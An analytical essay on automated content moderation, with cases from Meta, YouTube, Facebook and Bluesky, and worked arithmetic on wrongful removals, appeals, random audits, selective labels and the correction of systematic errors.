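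HMRC had little to gain by stopping payments before claimants replied. The benefit for one child is £27.05 a week, so waiting four weeks for replies from all 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost about £1 million if each had one child, compared with the £60 million HMRC estimates the rollout saved in total. It could also have tried to recover the £1 million. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the payroll check, gave people at least a month to respond before suspending payments, and began with only 50 new cases a week. Small batches limit how many people a wrong rule can affect before anyone notices the error. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed by July turned out to be ineligible, so the travel data are still useful for choosing whom to ask.

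### One cartoon in a matching bank

An error can also spread from a single human judgement. Meta's Media Matching Service banks hold hashes of pictures and videos that its reviewers have already judged. Depending on the bank, the software may delete a match, cover it with a warning or leave it alone, and it can search old posts as well as new uploads.

In September 2020, a Facebook user posted a comment containing a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, which turned the national police crest into a picture of three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta removed it because it matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations. The comment had been viewed three times, and no one had reported it. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) explains that the image was in the bank because of one reviewer's mistake.

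To guard against such mistakes, Meta required two reviewers to agree before an image entered this bank. On average, this could make a bank more accurate than separate reviews. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 5% of harmless cartoons, and each cartoon has 10,000 copies. If separate reviewers judge every copy, they will wrongly remove about 500 copies of each cartoon. If two reviewers decide once for all the copies, and their mistakes are independent, both will misjudge only 1 cartoon in 400, or an average of 25 wrongful removals per cartoon. But that one cartoon disappears completely, while under separate review about 9,500 copies of it would have stayed up. This may not matter much for a joke, but if the picture criticises the police during a wave of protests, the bank has removed political speech from the whole platform. Two reviewers with the same instructions may also misread a picture in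 the same way, so the real risk is probably higher than 1 in 400.

Each successful appeal restored only one copy and left the stored judgement in place. The Colombian user's own appeal failed because Meta decided that the cartoon broke a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later admitted that this decision was also wrong. It told the Board the number of removals but barred the Board from publishing it. If the 215 users who appealed were one in twenty of those affected, 4,300 users would have been affected.

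Around the time the Colombian user lost the post, Meta's software alerted an engineering team to the unusual number of removals and successful appeals. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case. Meta then took it out and reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find the common causes of false positives. The sweep should find such errors sooner, but in this case the cartoon stayed in the bank because no one acted on the alert.

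## What happened when platforms cut back human review

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent many of their content reviewers home and relied more on software. Both companies published figures for the months before and after. YouTube removed far more content than usual, while Facebook acted on much less self-harm content. In 2026 Meta, Facebook's owner, began replacing reviewers on purpose, but there is less evidence so far about the results.

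### YouTube chose to remove too much

YouTube normally has people review the videos its software flags. According to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), those reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. With too few reviewers during the pandemic, YouTube could have removed only what the remaining staff had time to check, which would have kept its decisions accurate but left more harmful videos up. Instead, it let the software remove videos that no reviewer had watched, knowing that some would be harmless. For violent extremism and child safety, it also accepted lower accuracy than usual, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

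| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos restored on appeal | about 41,000 | about 160,000 |

The removal counts come from Tubefilter (2020), the appeal counts from MyJoyOnline, and the 160,000 figure from Search Engine Journal. The 41,000 figure is a quarter of the earlier appeals.

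The share of removals that creators appealed barely changed, from 2.7% in the first quarter to 2.9% in the second. News reports emphasized that appeals had doubled, but removals had nearly doubled too. The success rate of appeals is better evidence that the software made more mistakes than the reviewers had. Creators may also have had less reason to appeal than before, because YouTube had stopped issuing strikes for videos it removed without human review, unless it was very confident that they broke a rule. Creators who accumulate strikes can eventually lose their whole channel.

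People whose videos are harmless are presumably more likely to appeal, so the success rate of appeals, about half, can't be applied to all removals. The 160,000 restored videos are about 1.4% of removals, but the true error rate could be many times higher because 97% of removals were never contested. The 1.4% is also approximate, since a video restored in one quarter may have been removed in the one before, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*.

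Comparing with the first quarter of 2020 may also overstate the increase in removals. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives 8,988,500 removals for April to June 2019, when YouTube had its usual staff. Compared with that quarter, removals rose by 27% rather than 87%. People stuck at home may have uploaded more videos, too. YouTube also lowered its standard of accuracy in some areas at the same time as it lost reviewers, so the figures show the combined effect of both changes.

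By September, YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. Its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the machines could not be as precise as people, and that the company had decided at the start of the pandemic which way to err. The return was partial, and reviewers went first to the areas where YouTube thought they mattered most.

### Facebook acted on less self-harm content

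The clearest change at Facebook was that it acted on fewer posts about suicide and self-injury. Rosen (2020), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, explained that the company relied heavily on people to review these posts and had fewer reviewers. Facebook gave priority to the most harmful ones.

| Suicide and self-injury posts acted on in 2020 | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
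|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 | 1.3 million | 2.5 million |
| Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million | 3.4 million |

Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Fourth Quarter 2020* (2021) attributes the rise on both platforms at the end of the year to "increased reviewer capacity".

The Facebook row is weaker evidence than it looks. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* reports that the company acted on 5 million such posts in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the fall from 5 million to 911,000 therefore happened in the first quarter of 2020, when reviewers were at their desks until March. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* also lists a later revision to Facebook's self-harm figures. Instagram's numbers fit the explanation better because they fell by 79% when reviewers left and recovered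 fully as reviewers returned. But by the end of the year Instagram was acting on 2.6 times as many posts as before the pandemic, so something besides the return of staff had probably changed.

The number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million over the same three months in which its action on self-harm fell. Rosen credits better software for English and wider automation in languages such as Spanish, Arabic and Burmese. Some of those removals may have been wrong, but Facebook was also too short of staff to offer appeals in every case, so the usual evidence of mistakes is missing. Much more is known about YouTube's mistakes because it put extra resources into appeals.

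### Why the same shortage had opposite effects

The difference comes from what the system does with flagged posts that nobody has time to read. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts, 600 of which break a rule, and reviewers never make mistakes. Most of the reviewers then leave, and the rest can read only 250 of the posts, chosen at random.

| | Violations removed | Harmless posts removed | Violations left up |
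|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| People review 250, software removes the rest | 600 | 300 | 0 |
| People review 250, the rest stay up | 150 | 0 | 450 |

Total removals rise by half if the software removes posts that no reviewer has read, and fall by three quarters if it leaves them up. YouTube deliberately chose to remove them. Facebook seems to have been closer to leaving them up when they concerned self-harm, perhaps because such a post may be a plea for help or an account of recovery, and removing it automatically could isolate someone in danger.

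Facebook's removals also fell because its reviewers' decisions helped to improve the software that finds identical and near-identical copies. If each picture that a reviewer confirms has 20 copies, losing 1,000 confirmations also means losing the removal of 20,000 copies. One reviewer's mistake about the Colombian cartoon spread in the same way, but here the copies did break the rules.

A platform that stops reviewing can therefore report more removals or fewer, depending on a default that it sets itself.

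### What Meta handed to AI in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its moderators. The AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, as well as areas where offenders keep changing their methods, such as drug sales and scams. The systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

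People would still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals over disabled accounts and on reports to the police. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that a model will take over only after it has consistently beaten the existing system in all its tests, including comparisons with the company's most experienced reviewers.

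Meta promises that people will make the final decision on an appeal against a disabled account, but it doesn't promise that a person will review the account before it is disabled. For a single removed post, Meta says only that the user can still appeal, without promising that a person will read the appeal.

The change also seems to have happened faster than "the next few years" suggests. According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), the Financial Times reported later in 2026 that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted the share to reach 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that the company expected to save billions of dollars a year. Meta disputes that cost was the motive and cites quality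 instead.

### Meta's test results

Meta's most impressive result was on adult sexual solicitation, where its AI caught twice as many violations as its review teams and the rate of mistakes fell by more than 60%. If the teams had found 1,000 violations and 10% of their removals were wrong, they would have wrongly removed about 111 posts. With twice the detection and a 4% error rate, the AI would have found 2,000 violations and wrongly removed about 83 posts. A platform can't get this result by moving a threshold, because that improves one measure at the expense of the other. If both measures improved on the same kind of content, the AI was better than the reviewers at telling violations from harmless posts.

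Other results are harder to interpret. Meta says one system stops 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, and that no review team had caught these attempts before. This protects the people targeted, but the figure doesn't include how many honest messages the system blocked. User reports about impersonation of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80%, but that figure doesn't cover impersonation of anyone else.

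Meta later made a broader claim, saying that its newer systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement in full. The claim is believable, because the current models that Majumdar and colleagues tested on Bluesky posts found several times as many violations as the platform's own mix of software and moderators. If Meta's figures hold up, the average decision has improved, and anyone who wants the reviewers back has to explain what they would add.

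Users could still be worse off in several ways. One is that the AI may handle more cases, since software can read far more posts than people can. If reviewers made 100,000 mistakes a month, the AI would make 87,000 on the same cases, but about 100,000 if it handled 15% more.

The average may also hide areas where the AI does worse. The overall improvement was 13%, much smaller than the 60% for sexual solicitation, so if Meta measured mistakes the same way both times, the AI must have improved by less than 13% on everything else combined. In some categories or languages, it may well make more mistakes than the reviewers. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that Meta didn't explain in its statements what it counted as a mistake or which languages it tested. In March, four co-chairs of the Oversight Board (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues)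 had already urged Meta, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, to publish how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones, though they welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for moderators.

Meta may also be using a different model by now. According to The Decoder, Meta had relied on Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Results from one model may not apply to the other.

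Finally, Meta compared AI with people, but the practical choice for a serious penalty is between AI alone and AI with a person who can block the penalty. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still prevent many wrongful bans, as in the earlier example of 1,000 proposed bans. The 13% figure doesn't show whether Meta's reviewers were doing that.

### What the staff say

On November 25, 2026, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who thought the change was going badly. They described "skeleton teams", and one tried to contact colleagues and found that Meta had disbanded their teams. Summaries of the article disagree about the size of the cuts. Dupré writes that some teams have two thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports cuts of half or two thirds.

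The employees said the AI misses nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removes posts that should stay up. They also said users now find it much harder to reach anyone who can correct a mistake, even if they know someone at the company.

These accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and staff who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong. The accounts therefore can't establish how often the AI errs or disprove Meta's average. But the employees are well placed to know whether a difficult case still reaches a person who understands it, and Meta's reply that users can appeal doesn't really answer that complaint. Both sides could be right if the AI makes fewer mistakes than reviewers did but each mistake has become harder to undo.

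### Counting takedowns from outside

Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, has counted a steep rise in cases, but press reports disagree on the numbers. bdnews24 reports 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. Infobae gives 657 as the total for all platforms, in 44 countries, with 514 of them on Meta's. Infobae's version is more detailed and probably correct. If so, the monthly average on Meta's platforms rose from about 18 to 86, nearly fivefold. With bdnews24's figures, the rise would be more than sixfold.

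A fivefold rise in this count doesn't show that wrongful takedowns rose fivefold. The group counts only the cases it could document, so the number goes up if more people hear of the group and get in touch. Some of the cases may not have been errors, and software may not have caused all of them. January and February also came before Meta's announcement. Another monitoring group, 7amleh, which tracks the treatment of Palestinian content, recorded 307 cases in May 2026 and 114 in June. 7amleh warns in its *Quarterly Report April* (2026) that a decrease in its figures may reflect changes in what users report. The same could be true of an increase.

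Hundreds of people reported disputes with Meta to Repro Uncensored, an outside group, and its records show that many were still waiting for an answer. The group has documented responses in only 98 of the 296 cases in which someone reported appealing, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of those responses.

An earlier policy change makes the effect of the AI even harder to isolate. Meta had already scaled back its automatic enforcement in 2025, and according to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, it halved the amount of harmful content its software removed. If abuse on Facebook is more common now than in 2024, the 2025 change may be the cause rather than the loss of reviewers in 2026.

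In October 2026 Meta confirmed that its software had removed accounts belonging to No Kings, a protest movement against some of President Trump's policies, on a weekend when the movement had planned demonstrations across the United States. The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes Meta's spokesman Andy Stone as saying the automated action was "clearly taken in error". The main trigger was a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour, not anything it had posted.

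This makes the case poor evidence about the new language models, since a system that detects unusual activity could have made the same mistake years ago. It does support reviewing prominent accounts before acting against them, because a person who opened the account would have seen at once that it belonged to a well-known political movement with a demonstration that weekend. Restoring the account on Monday was too late for the demonstration. The Oversight Board said that the accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's programme of extra checks for certain accounts, which would probably have prevented the error.

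### How much moderation is automatic

Meta is cutting moderation staff, and RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok plans to cut 300 jobs in Dublin, largely in trust and safety, as it adopts newer technology.

Figures for how much of this work software now does are easy to misread because companies count different things. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), software was the first to detect 95% of the videos that YouTube removed in the spring of 2020. In normal times, people checked many of those videos before YouTube took them down. Meta's "half" is a share of the requests that would once have gone to a reviewer. It excludes everything the older software was already removing by itself, so the share of removals that no person sees could be much higher.

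Bluesky publishes every label its moderation service applies, so outsiders can study the service independently. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025. They used the delay before a label appeared as a clue to whether a person or software had applied it. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the label "porn", too fast for a human queue, and 8.4 days for the label "rude". A long delay is weaker evidence of human review, since software may label a post only after a user reports it days later. But Bluesky's transparency report also describes a mix of automation and human judgement.

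More than nine in ten of the labels on Bluesky were for pornography, other sexual content or nudity. An overall figure for all labels would therefore make the platform's moderation look almost fully automated, although decisions that call for more judgement still seem to depend largely on people. The automatic action is also often mild. Depending on the label and the reader's settings, Bluesky may hide a post from feeds, cover it with a warning or just show the label.

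Singh and colleagues then checked 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In another 1,000 posts chosen at random, they judged 4.5 times as many to be harmful as Bluesky had labelled, so the service had caught only about 22% of what they considered harmful. The 22% is approximate because it relies on the researchers' own judgments and a random sample contains few harmful posts.

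These percentages don't show how much less useful a label is when it arrives late. Of the posts labelled rude, 96% are replies, and after eight days the argument is usually over and most of its readers have gone. More reviewers could shorten the wait, but they would not help with harmful posts that neither the software nor any user had flagged.

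## Appeals and audits after the action

A platform that acts before a person reviews the case can discover its mistakes when users appeal or when its staff audit completed actions. Appeals can reveal a fault quickly, but they are a poor guide to the number of mistakes. Random audits measure the error rate well, though they can take a long time to find any particular fault.

### Who appeals

Users appeal only if they notice the action and think contesting it is worth the effort. Someone who loses an account may also lose access to the appeal form.

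In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete her accounts for fraud and deception. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Facebook and Instagram with nearly a million followers, so she had a strong reason to appeal. A week after she did, Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. People with less to lose would presumably have given up sooner or never tried. Constantin (2026) retells the case from the New York Times in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Meta replied that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised, so the case is not evidence about its newest models.

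Suppose two platforms each remove 100,000 posts and judge every appeal correctly:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of wronged users who appeal | 30% | 6% |
| Appeals from wronged users | 600 | 600 |
| Appeals from users who broke a rule | 900 | 900 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 40% | 40% |

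The platforms would publish identical appeal statistics, although B makes five times as many mistakes. B could lower its appeal rate by making its appeal form harder to find.

The lack of an appeal doesn't prove that an action was right, either. In February 2026 Meta disabled an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement, and whose name contained a racial slur. The owner never appealed, perhaps because they accepted the decision or didn't care about an account with no other posts. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) explains that the Board is considering the ban anyway because Meta referred it.

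### Threats that Meta missed

False negatives rarely lead to an appeal, and the people harmed may get no answer when they report a post.

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) is its first decision about a whole account. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed the complaint to internal teams. After the first review, Meta removed a post that insulted her sexually. It found the threats only after her contacts raised the case again, and then permanently disabled the account. The Board agreed with the ban but noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

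The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case, mostly about the opposite error. They came largely from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought its reason was wrong. Many said Meta had accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material, and some complained that it had rejected their appeals within moments. The comments can't establish an error rate, because people with a grievance chose to write and some of them may have broken the rules. But even a tiny error rate would affect many people. Board member Michael McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year. Most are presumably fake, but if Meta is wrong about 1 in 10,000, it wrongly disables 100,000 accounts for every billion.

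Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations. It said platforms should tell users what part automation played, let them explain their appeal in writing, and keep the reasons and the appeal form available to people who have lost their accounts. The Board considers an appeal ineffective if the platform repeats the same automated process with the same inputs. It wants platforms to use AI for more thorough reviews and to prioritize human review in "edge cases", especially when a single violation can lead to the loss of an account, but it doesn't ask for human review of every appeal.

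Someone still has to decide which appeals are edge cases that need human review. If the software selects only cases with low confidence scores, a wrongful ban with a score of 0.99 will never reach a person. Selecting cases by the severity of the penalty and what the user writes would be safer. A person would then read the appeal of anyone who faces a permanent ban and gives a specific explanation.

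### What outside reviewers overturn

Users in the European Union can also take a dispute to an independent body, whose decisions do not bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 10,200 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026, mostly about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. In fewer than 3,000 of these cases could the Centre examine the content:

| Subject of the dispute | Decisions after examining the content | Share overturned |
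|---|---|---|
| Content the platform removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All | about 2,900 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, so the Centre decided for the user by default. Those decisions don't show whether the platform was right. Including them would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

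The figure for suspended accounts is the least certain. Meta supplied content for fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram suspensions, and the cases it could document may differ from the rest.

User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, also reports a rate of 72.1% for cases with a substantive review, which is the better guide to mistakes. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in showing that the body is needed. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports a lower rate across dispute bodies, 52% of cases closed in the first half of 2025. Platforms also reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that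 users appealed to them directly over about two years.

These rates cover only decisions that someone contested. The disputes about content left up are especially selective, because many came from organisations that look for hate speech. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, submitted mostly Slovak-language posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of the digiQ cases it could examine. This shows that organisations can expose false negatives by searching for them, but it doesn't mean that platforms misjudge 84% of Slovak posts.

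Platforms often leave their decisions in place even after a user wins a dispute. According to Eder and colleagues, the final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta's platforms. Users may also wait a long time for a decision, which took Appeals Centre Europe 65 days on average.

### Measuring precision from a sample

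A random audit includes people who would never have appealed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company does this for Facebook and Instagram. Meta samples the content it acted on, in several languages, and people label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta estimates precision as the share labeled violating, with a 95% range to account for chance in the sampling.

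| Period | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | above 90% | above 87% |
| End of June 2026 | about 91% | about 92% |

On Instagram, the share of Meta's actions that were wrong may have fallen from almost 13% to about 8%, while Facebook's seems to have changed little. The earlier figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the later ones from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta was starting to hand more enforcement to newer AI during this time, so the figures are some evidence that accuracy didn't collapse. But they combine all of Meta's methods, old and new, and measure decisions about content, so they can't show how often Meta wrongly disables an account.

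They are also consistent with the much higher overturn rates in Europe. If about 9% of all removals are wrong and wronged users are more likely to complain, 30% of internal appeals and 52% of outside disputes over removals could well succeed.

A platform can estimate its overall precision from a fairly small random sample. If precision is near 91%, a sample of 1,000 items gives a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points. Measuring each category separately is harder, because a category with 50 items in the sample has a margin of about 8 points. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) says that when a category has too few samples, the company uses the precision of a broader group instead. A fault confined to a small category could therefore go unnoticed.

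Labellers make mistakes too, which can make the measured precision too low or too high. If the true precision is 90% and labellers misjudge 5% of items at random, the measured precision will be 86%, because there are many more correct removals to mislabel than wrong ones. But if labellers make the same mistakes as the classifier about jokes or slurs, they will confirm its errors, and the measured precision will be too high.

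Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows how labelling can affect an audit. Meta samples content to estimate *prevalence*, or how much violating material people see, as its main check on false negatives. Its estimate for adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It also announced that it would begin using AI to help measure prevalence. If the measuring model has the same blind spots as the model that enforces the rules, the statistics will omit the violations that both miss.

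### One removal in ten, or one post in a thousand

For the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, and also that about one removal in ten was wrong. Both can be true, because

share of all content wrongly removed = share removed × (1 − precision)

If people publish a million posts and Meta removes 0.9% of them, it removes 9,000. If a tenth of those removals are wrong, Meta has wrongly removed 900 posts, or 0.09% of the million. The one in ten is the relevant figure for judging the software's decisions, because the 0.09% mostly reflects how rarely Meta removes anything. A platform that removed only 1 post in 10,000 and was wrong every time would have wrongly removed just 0.01% of content.

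Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* that the counts behind these percentages are more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's summary of the quarter doesn't include the counts, but they fit its percentages. At the stated precision, they imply more than 365 million removals on Facebook and at least about 125 million on Instagram, together well under 1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items people published. The 52.7 million mistakes are well under 0.1% of those items and amount to about 570,000 wrongful removals a day.

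Meta calculates such counts separately for each type of violation and then adds them up. Suppose it removes 300 million items for spam with 95% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement with 70% precision. It has made 15 million mistakes about spam and 2.4 million about violence. Applying the overall precision of about 94% to the violence category would give only about 450,000 mistakes, less than a fifth of the true number.

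Long reporting periods can also hide a fault. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug raised false positives by more than 100% for what Meta calls "a very brief period". If false positives doubled from the previous quarter's rate for three days, Meta would have wrongly removed an extra 1.7 million items. But the quarter's total false positives would have risen by only about 3%, and precision would have fallen by about 0.3 percentage points, which a modest sample could easily miss.

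### What would have happened without the action

An auditor can check whether a removed post broke a rule if the platform kept a copy. A prediction is harder to check when acting on it prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a platform bans 10,000 new accounts a month because its software predicts they will run scams. None of the banned accounts runs a scam, but that would also be true if the platform had banned 10,000 accounts at random. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

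The platform sees what happens next only on the accounts it left open, which are the ones its software classified as safe. Retraining the software on those accounts provides no evidence about whether the bans were justified. Researchers studying the Allegheny child-welfare tool faced a similar gap, because they could see whether a case led to services only if the county had investigated it.

Prior review used to fill part of this gap. When a reviewer cleared a flagged account, it stayed open, and the platform could see what its owner did next. Without reviewers, a platform could leave a small random share of flagged accounts open. For example, it might leave 200 of the 10,000 open, limit how many messages they can send, and watch them. If 120 turn out to be scammers, about 60% of the bans are justified, give or take 7 percentage points.

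This test leaves 120 scammers active, and the people they contact never agreed to take part. That may be acceptable for minor spam, but a platform should not leave death threats up to see whether anyone carries them out. In such cases, it can ask investigators to read the account's history without seeing the score. They can judge whether the evidence supported the ban, but they can't know what the person would have done.

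### How many people an audit lets through

Suppose a platform audits a random fraction f of its actions. The chance that it audits none of the first k wrong actions is (1 − f)^k. Adding these chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the average number of wrong actions up to and including the first one in the sample:

1 + (1 − f) + (1 − f)² + … = 1/f

At 1,000 audits per million actions, the audited fraction f is 0.001, so a fault affects 1,000 people on average before an auditor sees the first case. This average doesn't depend on how rare the fault is, because correct actions don't enter the calculation, but a rarer fault takes longer to find. A fault that affects 10,000 people a day first appears in the sample after about two and a half hours on average, and one that affects 10 people a day after 100 days.

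The platform has an even chance of sampling a case within the first 693 wrong actions, but one time in twenty it takes about 3,000 or more. If the auditor recognises the mistake only half the time, the average number of wrong actions before detection doubles from 1,000 to 2,000. If the platform also waits for three similar mistakes before investigating, the average rises to 6,000.

Discord issued about 8,000 wrongful bans, roughly 134 a day. Auditing one ban in a thousand would have turned up about eight of them, the first after about a week. Someone would still have had to notice that staff had already cleared the account and that the ban was still in force.

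Appeals can reveal a fault sooner than the audit. If 3% of wronged users appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the first successful appeal comes after about 67 wrong actions on average, compared with 1,000 for the audit. Appeals reveal a fault only if someone looks for patterns in the successful ones, and only if the fault leaves people able to appeal.

A platform can also audit severe actions more often than mild ones. Suppose 20,000 of its million actions are bans. If it audits a tenth of the bans and one in a thousand of the other actions, it needs 2,980 audits instead of 1,000. A fault in the bans then affects 10 people on average before the platform audits one of their bans.

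### Holding an account before banning it

Finding a mistake helps the user only if the platform can still undo the harm. A temporary hold limits that harm from the start, but Instagram has few such holds. The Oversight Board found that Meta had imposed ten restrictions on the account that threatened the journalist, seven of them for 30 days. Each restriction only prevented the user from broadcasting live, a feature available only to people with more than 1,000 followers. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. The Board suggests a read-only mode that would stop a user from posting for a set time.

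A hold can also give a person time to read the case before a permanent ban. Constantin writes that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and that she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta staff on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened. A hold would have stopped the hackers while keeping the accounts for Rodney. In its March announcement, Meta described AI that had recognised a takeover from a login in a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. It could use the same signals to choose a hold over a ban.

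The platform also has to decide what happens when the hold runs out. If the hold becomes a ban when the user doesn't reply, people who miss the message will lose their accounts, much as people who missed a Robodebt letter ended up with debts. If it lapses and the review queue is slow, some offenders will return before anyone has read their cases. Lapsing probably does less harm for most rule violations, but after a credible death threat the platform should extend the hold until a person has read the case.

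A platform also shouldn't delete anything while a later review could still reverse the action. When Meta refused Hanson's appeal, it said it would permanently delete all her information. After such a deletion, a reviewer who finds that the action was a mistake can't restore the account as it was.

### An appeal that isn't a rerun

A second review is useful when the reviewer has different information or different weaknesses from the first. A person who reads the user's explanation without seeing the first verdict has both. Another AI model might also help, but models trained on similar data may make some of the same errors.

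The dispute bodies provide some evidence that a second look matters. At the start of a case, the body sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can reverse its decision before the body rules. According to Eder and colleagues, platforms did this in 35.8% of the cases that User Rights completed. The rate was above half at one platform and about 2% at another. Because platforms pay for these proceedings, some may have reversed decisions to avoid an argument, but many of these users were presumably right.

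Constantin describes the refusal Hanson received as automated, although Meta promised to keep people involved in appeals over disabled accounts. Meta could settle such doubts by telling each user whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

Having people read every appeal would be expensive but not absurd. The 165 million appeals in the European Commission's figures come to about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, a day's appeals would take almost 19,000 hours to read, enough work for about 2,700 people on seven-hour days. The platforms would share that cost, and they could start with appeals against bans. A better appeal process would attract more appeals, though, including more from people who broke the rules.

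### Correcting every case with the same cause

A successful appeal normally helps one person. People who never appealed stay banned or lose their posts for good unless the platform looks for other cases with the same cause. Michigan's review of its fraud findings covered penalties that nobody had appealed.

To use successful appeals routinely to correct other mistakes, a platform has to record why it took each action, including the model version, the threshold, the rule and any stored image that the post matched. When an appeal succeeds, it can then search for other actions with the same cause. If the cause was a wrong entry in a matching bank, it can restore identical copies automatically and lift the resulting penalties. Posts that a classifier only rates as similar need another review, because one person may quote a slur to condemn it while another uses it as an insult.

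The Colombian police cartoon shows how little evidence such a search needs. Suppose reviewers wrongly grant 5% of appeals against a correct entry in the bank. Three successes in a row would then happen by chance only once in 8,000 times, which would be good reason to suspend the entry. At the cartoon's 98% success rate, the first three appeals had a 94% chance of all succeeding. According to Meta's response, the Board later recommended a limit on the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it if it proves harmless. Without such a limit, a platform can keep removing copies after it has identified the mistake, while the correction waits in a queue.

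### Stopping when the numbers jump

Some faults affect so many people at once that a platform should not wait for audits or appeals to catch them. Suppose a rule normally leads to about 100 bans an hour, and a bug adds 5,000 more each hour. If the software stops issuing bans after 300 in an hour, it will stop in less than four minutes. If the platform relies on a daily report, the bug could ban 120,000 people before anyone notices.

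Enforcement can jump even when the software has no fault. Meta lists major events and attacks by hostile users among the causes of temporary rises. If the alarm stopped all action, spammers could set it off on purpose and then post freely. The software should therefore switch from bans to temporary holds while people check a random sample of the new cases. At five minutes per case, ten people could check 50 cases in 25 minutes. If 47 of the 50 broke a rule, the platform can resume the bans. If only ten did, the platform should fix the fault and release everyone caught by it.

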